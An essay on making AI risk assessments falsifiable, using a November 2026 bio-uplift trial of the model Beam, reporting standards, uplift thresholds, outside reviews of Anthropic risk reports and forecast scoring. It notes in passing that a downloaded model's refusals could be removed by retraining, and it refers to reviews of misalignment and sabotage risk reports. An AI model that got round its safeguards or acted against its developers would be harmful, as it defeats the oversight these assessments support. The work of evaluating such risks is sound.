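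Waiting to see whether misuse occurs is a usable test for ordinary cybercrime, where attacks are frequent, most victims eventually notice, and a single attack is rarely catastrophic. It is an equally poor test for epidemic weapons and for a rare cyberattack that could shut down a country's power supply. Small-scale poisonings fall in between, because police have a better chance of catching the people who attempt them and each one harms far fewer people than an epidemic would. But a steady number of poisonings would not show that epidemic weapons remained out of reach, since making a toxin requires different skills from making a virus that spreads.

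## How to make an assessment testable

Assessors can write claims that a trial, a benchmark or an outside reviewer could contradict within months, so that nobody has to wait for an epidemic to learn that a reassurance was wrong. They seldom do. Reflection's November 2026 reassurance about its AI model Beam is a good example to rewrite because the company published the scores. Anyone can download Beam, so Reflection can't take it back.

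### What the Beam trial supports

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education and at most an undergraduate degree. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a virus that had once caused a pandemic. Ten could use only Beam, and the other ten only Kimi K3, another downloadable model. An expert marked the plans against 14 criteria.

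| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who scored zero | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Highest score | About 4 | 56 |

Reflection saw a slight safety advantage for Beam but acknowledged that the sample was small and that one person accounted for most of the difference. It said it could conclude only that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

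Even that conclusion goes too far. The trial could not measure uplift, because everyone in it worked with a model. If ten people with only the internet had all scored zero, the 56 might suggest that Kimi K3 helped somebody a great deal. The comparison between the two models also depends heavily on one person's score. If the person who scored 56 had swapped places with someone in the Beam group who scored zero, and had done equally well there, the averages would have been 6.0 for Beam and 1.0 for Kimi K3.

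The data do support a weaker conclusion, which is that Beam probably doesn't enable half of such people to write a plan that scores above zero. If it did, there would be only about a 1% chance that at most one person in ten would succeed. But ten people are too few to rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. Although no Beam user came near a score of 50, the true share who would reach it could be as high as 26%.

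Refusals may also have lowered the scores. On a separate benchmark, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biological requests. If the version in the trial refused as often, some of the zeros may reflect refusals. Someone could remove those refusals by retraining a downloaded copy.

Reflection treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several. It rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" partly because comparable models were already available, a reason that doesn't depend on the trial. But it did not specify a trial result that would have changed the rating.

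### Rewriting the conclusion

A testable version needs a threat model, a threshold for harm, a probability and an expiry date. With figures chosen only for illustration, it might read:

> An independent group gives 120 people without scientific training internet access and a copy of Beam that no longer refuses requests. It gives another 120 only internet access. There is an 85% probability that, after five hours, the share of people scoring at least 50 will be less than 10 percentage points higher in the group with Beam. The claim expires on 1 June 2027.

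Reflection would also have to say how to interpret the result. The claim could be counted as failing if the measured gap is 10 points or more, as holding if the whole 95% confidence interval is below 10 points, and as unresolved otherwise. If 2% of people reach 50 with only the internet, a trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%.

A stated threat model prevents assessors from redefining their claim later. If novices did well with Beam, Reflection could not reply that it had only meant people who also lacked internet access. But the claim would not cover a trained biologist who used Beam for six months. The threshold is a judgement, because nobody knows how many deaths correspond to 10 percentage points on a written test.

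The probability exposes overconfidence, but only over many claims, since one failure at 85% proves little. The expiry date stops people from citing an old result as evidence about new models, as they could with RAND's 2024 study of models from summer 2023. An assessment can also expire when conditions change. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic applied its argument to future models only within a specified scope. An expiry date limits how outdated an assessment can become through gradual change, and a condition can end it early after a sudden change. Beam's claim could have both an expiry date and a condition that ends it early if somebody releases software that greatly improves the model's results.

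### Assumptions, indicators and conditional forecasts

Intelligence agencies use a set of procedures called structured analytic techniques, which make analysts lay out their reasoning so that colleagues can challenge it. One is to list the key assumptions behind a judgement. Each becomes more useful if the assessor also writes down an observation that would defeat it. For Beam, the list might look like this:

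| Assumption behind the reassurance | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|
| People would do about as well without a model | In a larger trial, clearly fewer people reach 50 with only the internet |
| Refusals did not cause the zeros | Scores rise with a copy that does not refuse |
| Five hours is enough time | Scores climb steeply when people get several days |
| One expert's marks are reliable | A second expert disagrees about which plans could work |
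| Novices are the main concern | Trained biologists gain much more from Beam than novices do |

In an August 2026 report, Anthropic divided its argument about misalignment (AI models acting against their developers' intentions) into eight numbered claims, one of which was that its threat models were sufficient. A critic can therefore challenge one claim without disputing the whole report.

Such a list is useful only if somebody looks for the observations on it. The gap in Anthropic's filters opened in May 2025, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic could have found it much sooner by routinely counting unfiltered conversations. A list also can't include assumptions that nobody noticed they were making.

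In another technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts compare each piece of evidence with every explanation and give most weight to evidence that counts against an explanation. Using it in 2002 might have reminded analysts that finding no weapons in Iraq also fitted the hypothesis that there were none. But the evidence that it works is weak. In a 2019 experiment with 50 intelligence analysts, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel found mixed evidence that it reduced bias, and signs that it could make judgements less consistent. The stronger argument for these techniques is that they help other people find mistakes.

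Indicators are signs that assessors agree in advance to treat as evidence of growing danger. If the CIA's analysts had agreed before 1947 that a large Soviet supply of pure calcium would indicate a large atomic programme, they would have found that evidence harder to dismiss. Indicators miss anything an adversary hides or nobody anticipates, and assessors can change them later. Anthropic's August report, for example, included updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. There may have been good reasons for the change, but readers can compare ratings over time only if the company also applies the new thresholds to its older models.

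A conditional forecast goes further by stating how much an observation would change the estimate. After the Active Site trial, forecasters put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.2%, or 0.7% if a repeat found much more uplift. Suppose a forecaster with those estimates gives that result a 10% chance. The estimate if it doesn't happen must then be about 0.14%, because

0.10 × 0.7% + 0.90 × 0.14% ≈ 0.2%

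A forecaster who would raise a threat estimate after bad news must also be willing to lower it, if only slightly, after good news. Writing down both changes in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. The numbers may still be wrong, and real results often fall between the ones forecasters considered.

### A standard for reports

Readers can check a claim only if the assessor explains how the evidence came about. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. It has six parts:

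- the threat model, and any results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out
- the number of questions, how experts wrote them and how graders marked them
- the exact model, its active safeguards and the methods used to get its best performance
- the scores, with their uncertainty
- how well people did, or why no human comparison was possible
- the conclusion, what would falsify it, forecasts of near-term performance and any notable disagreements

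In the last part, companies must also report how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before release. This would show whether anyone had time to act on a bad result.

STREAM would have exposed some weaknesses in earlier studies, although its first version gives only preliminary guidance on trials with people. Anthropic's 2024 report of "minor uplift" would have failed on basic details because it gave no number of participants. OpenAI would have had to state in advance what gain in accuracy it considered dangerous, and to report whether it had registered its analysis before seeing the data. RAND would have had to report the uncertainty that its phrase "did not measurably change" leaves out.

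The standard covers reporting, not the quality of the test. Even if RAND had disclosed every detail, its study would still have had only four internet-only teams. A checklist also would not have revealed that many participants in the Active Site trial had used the wrong materials. Researchers discovered that by reading laboratory notebooks.

### A threshold for trials

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, propose rules for the trials themselves in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Under these rules, researchers would settle three matters before collecting data.

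The framework first defines the participants, who should have some relevant education but not much. For biology, they need at least one college course in a relevant life science but cannot have completed a degree in the field. The framework then limits the attacks to those intended to cause at least 100 casualties. It also sets a threshold for "material" uplift. The model must raise scores on at least one measure by at least 10% of the scale, and the increase must be significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction. This must hold both for people who use the model to write a plan from scratch and for people who use it to revise a plan they wrote without it. Supporting criteria include whether experts think the plans would succeed more often than real attempts have.

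Gupta and colleagues tried the framework on an unreleased model. They invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants, divided among the four kinds of weapon. Experts marked each plan four to six times without knowing who had used the model. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The company added safeguards, repeated the test and found that the model no longer exceeded the threshold. The study found no material uplift for biology, although experts rated 19% of the model-assisted plans as having expert-level instruction.

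These rules would have ruled out the Beam trial as a test of uplift, since they require a group with only public tools. (Nemesys Insights also built Beam's marking scheme.) RAND's study would have been too small as well. The threshold of ten percent of the scale is 0.8 points in RAND's case, but the study had a good chance of detecting only gains of 1.4 points or more. OpenAI's biologists gained 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, which falls just short of the threshold even without the disputed correction. Gupta and colleagues wrongly write that OpenAI's study had no control group.

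The framework is better at preventing false alarms than false reassurance. Its rules would not count a model's help as material if the model helped with new plans but not with revising old ones, even though such help would benefit an attacker starting from scratch.

The framework can also miss uplift that meets its own threshold. The biology comparison had 49 people with the model and 90 without it. Suppose experts' scores on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2, and the correction covers 20 comparisons. A true gain of one point, exactly 10% of the scale, would then be statistically significant on any single measure only about 42% of the time. Real help would probably raise scores on several measures, which improves the odds of detecting it, but the gain would also have to appear in the revised plans.

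To fix this, researchers should use a separate rule for reassurance and conclude that material uplift is absent only if the whole confidence interval is below the threshold, as in the rewritten Beam claim. Otherwise, they should report that they don't know. The upper end of RAND's interval, 0.8 points, would have been right at the threshold.

### Outside review

Anthropic's August risk report contained a claim that an outsider could check. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible.

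In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had read the private version of the report and calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

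METR also estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). If the interval is read as a probability range, there is about a 37% chance that the true figure is above two. The comparison isn't exact, because METR measured the models' progress, which has causes other than AI, and included months after the August report's July cut-off. Even so, "not yet" conveys much more certainty than either METR or Anthropic had.

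Anthropic's public statement may have been true, but it left out how close the company thought it was to the threshold, which a stated probability would have conveyed. Because the threshold was a number, METR could show exactly where the public and private versions differed.

Reviewers also need access to the underlying data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes called their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. They had only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Reviewers who have only the report can find weak reasoning, but they can't easily find facts it omits. For the November assessment, METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models and could interview staff.

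### Secrecy

METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers could not check it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying.

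This is a reasonable defence, and the problem is worse in biology, where details of a test could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that body. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests a confidential annex for regulators on how companies guard against malicious insiders. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

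Under each of these arrangements, the public has to trust somebody. But the need for secrecy is a better reason to hide how a test worked than to hide how uncertain its conclusion is. A company can publish a probability without revealing how to make a virus. If even the claim is sensitive, the company can give a dated copy to an outside body to score later.

### Trials that are slower than releases

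Companies release new models far faster than researchers can run laboratory trials. The Active Site co-author who proposed a trial every six months, writing for METR, accepts that running one for every release is infeasible. Companies would therefore still rely on benchmarks between trials. But most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy. If the danger seemed pressing, researchers could run a continuous trial, recruiting new participants as new models appeared.

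To tell whether a reassuring result still holds, researchers have to repeat the same test rather than run a series of different ones, and keep some conditions fixed. If a later trial uses newer models, better-trained participants and more time, nobody can tell which change raised the scores. A test also becomes less useful once models score near its maximum. ai.rud.is notes that this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research, leaving the company less confident in its "low" rating.

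Regular trials work best if companies decide in advance how they will respond to each result. Safeguards can take months to develop, so a company that starts work on them only after a bad result may be too late. The proposal also assumes that a few months of somewhat higher risk are tolerable. For a downloadable model such as Beam, the trial has to come before release.

Companies often have some time to run a trial before a model becomes public. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies first use their best models internally for weeks or months. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public announcement. Six weeks is too short for another eight-week laboratory trial, but long enough for a written trial larger than Reflection's. Delaney and colleagues also recommend a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially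 more capable model internally. California law already requires reports on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and companies could use those dates to renew or withdraw older claims.

### Events that almost never happen

If an assessor puts the yearly chance of an epidemic attack at 0.15%, no one can score that estimate within the assessor's lifetime, but parts of the argument behind it can be tested much sooner. Righetti's estimate, for example, depends on how many people could make a virus with AI's help. An assessor can forecast the result of next year's novice trial, or whether a model will match a team of specialists by a certain date.

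Good scores on these forecasts would be some reason to trust the assessor's view of what AI can do. They would be little help in judging the assessor's estimate of how many people want to attack, which may be the most important number and is the hardest to test, so the final estimate remains a judgement. However, there is less reason to believe an assessor's estimate for the epidemic if they have been wrong about every trial.

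### Hedging to avoid a bad score

Scoring might encourage assessors to retreat to vague statements or to probabilities near 50%. The Brier score discourages the second tactic. If an assessor believes that the probability is p but states q, the expected score gets worse by

(q − p)²

An assessor who believes an event has a 10% chance but reports 50% worsens their expected Brier score by 0.16, so honesty is the best strategy on questions like these. For rare events the penalty is tiny. Reporting 5% instead of 0.15% adds only about 0.002, which deters assessors less than the embarrassment of having dismissed a disaster. Those who fear blame can therefore exaggerate small risks with almost no penalty, which is another reason to score assessors mainly on trials and milestones.

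Vague wording needs a different remedy, because nobody can score a claim that a risk "remains distant" or that a company "cannot rule out" harm as written. If it is clear what event would count, a scorer could treat any claim without a probability as a forecast of 50%. The assessor would then receive a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, so almost any honest probability would do better. If the event is unclear, the scorer can only classify the claim as too vague.

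Assessors might still publish only the claims they expect to get right. To prevent this, an outside body could keep a public register and enter every risk claim from a company or agency on the day it appears, including claims the assessor later withdraws. Each entry would need the claim's expiry date and the result that would count against the claim. Reflection could enter its claim about Beam now, before anyone runs the larger trial.
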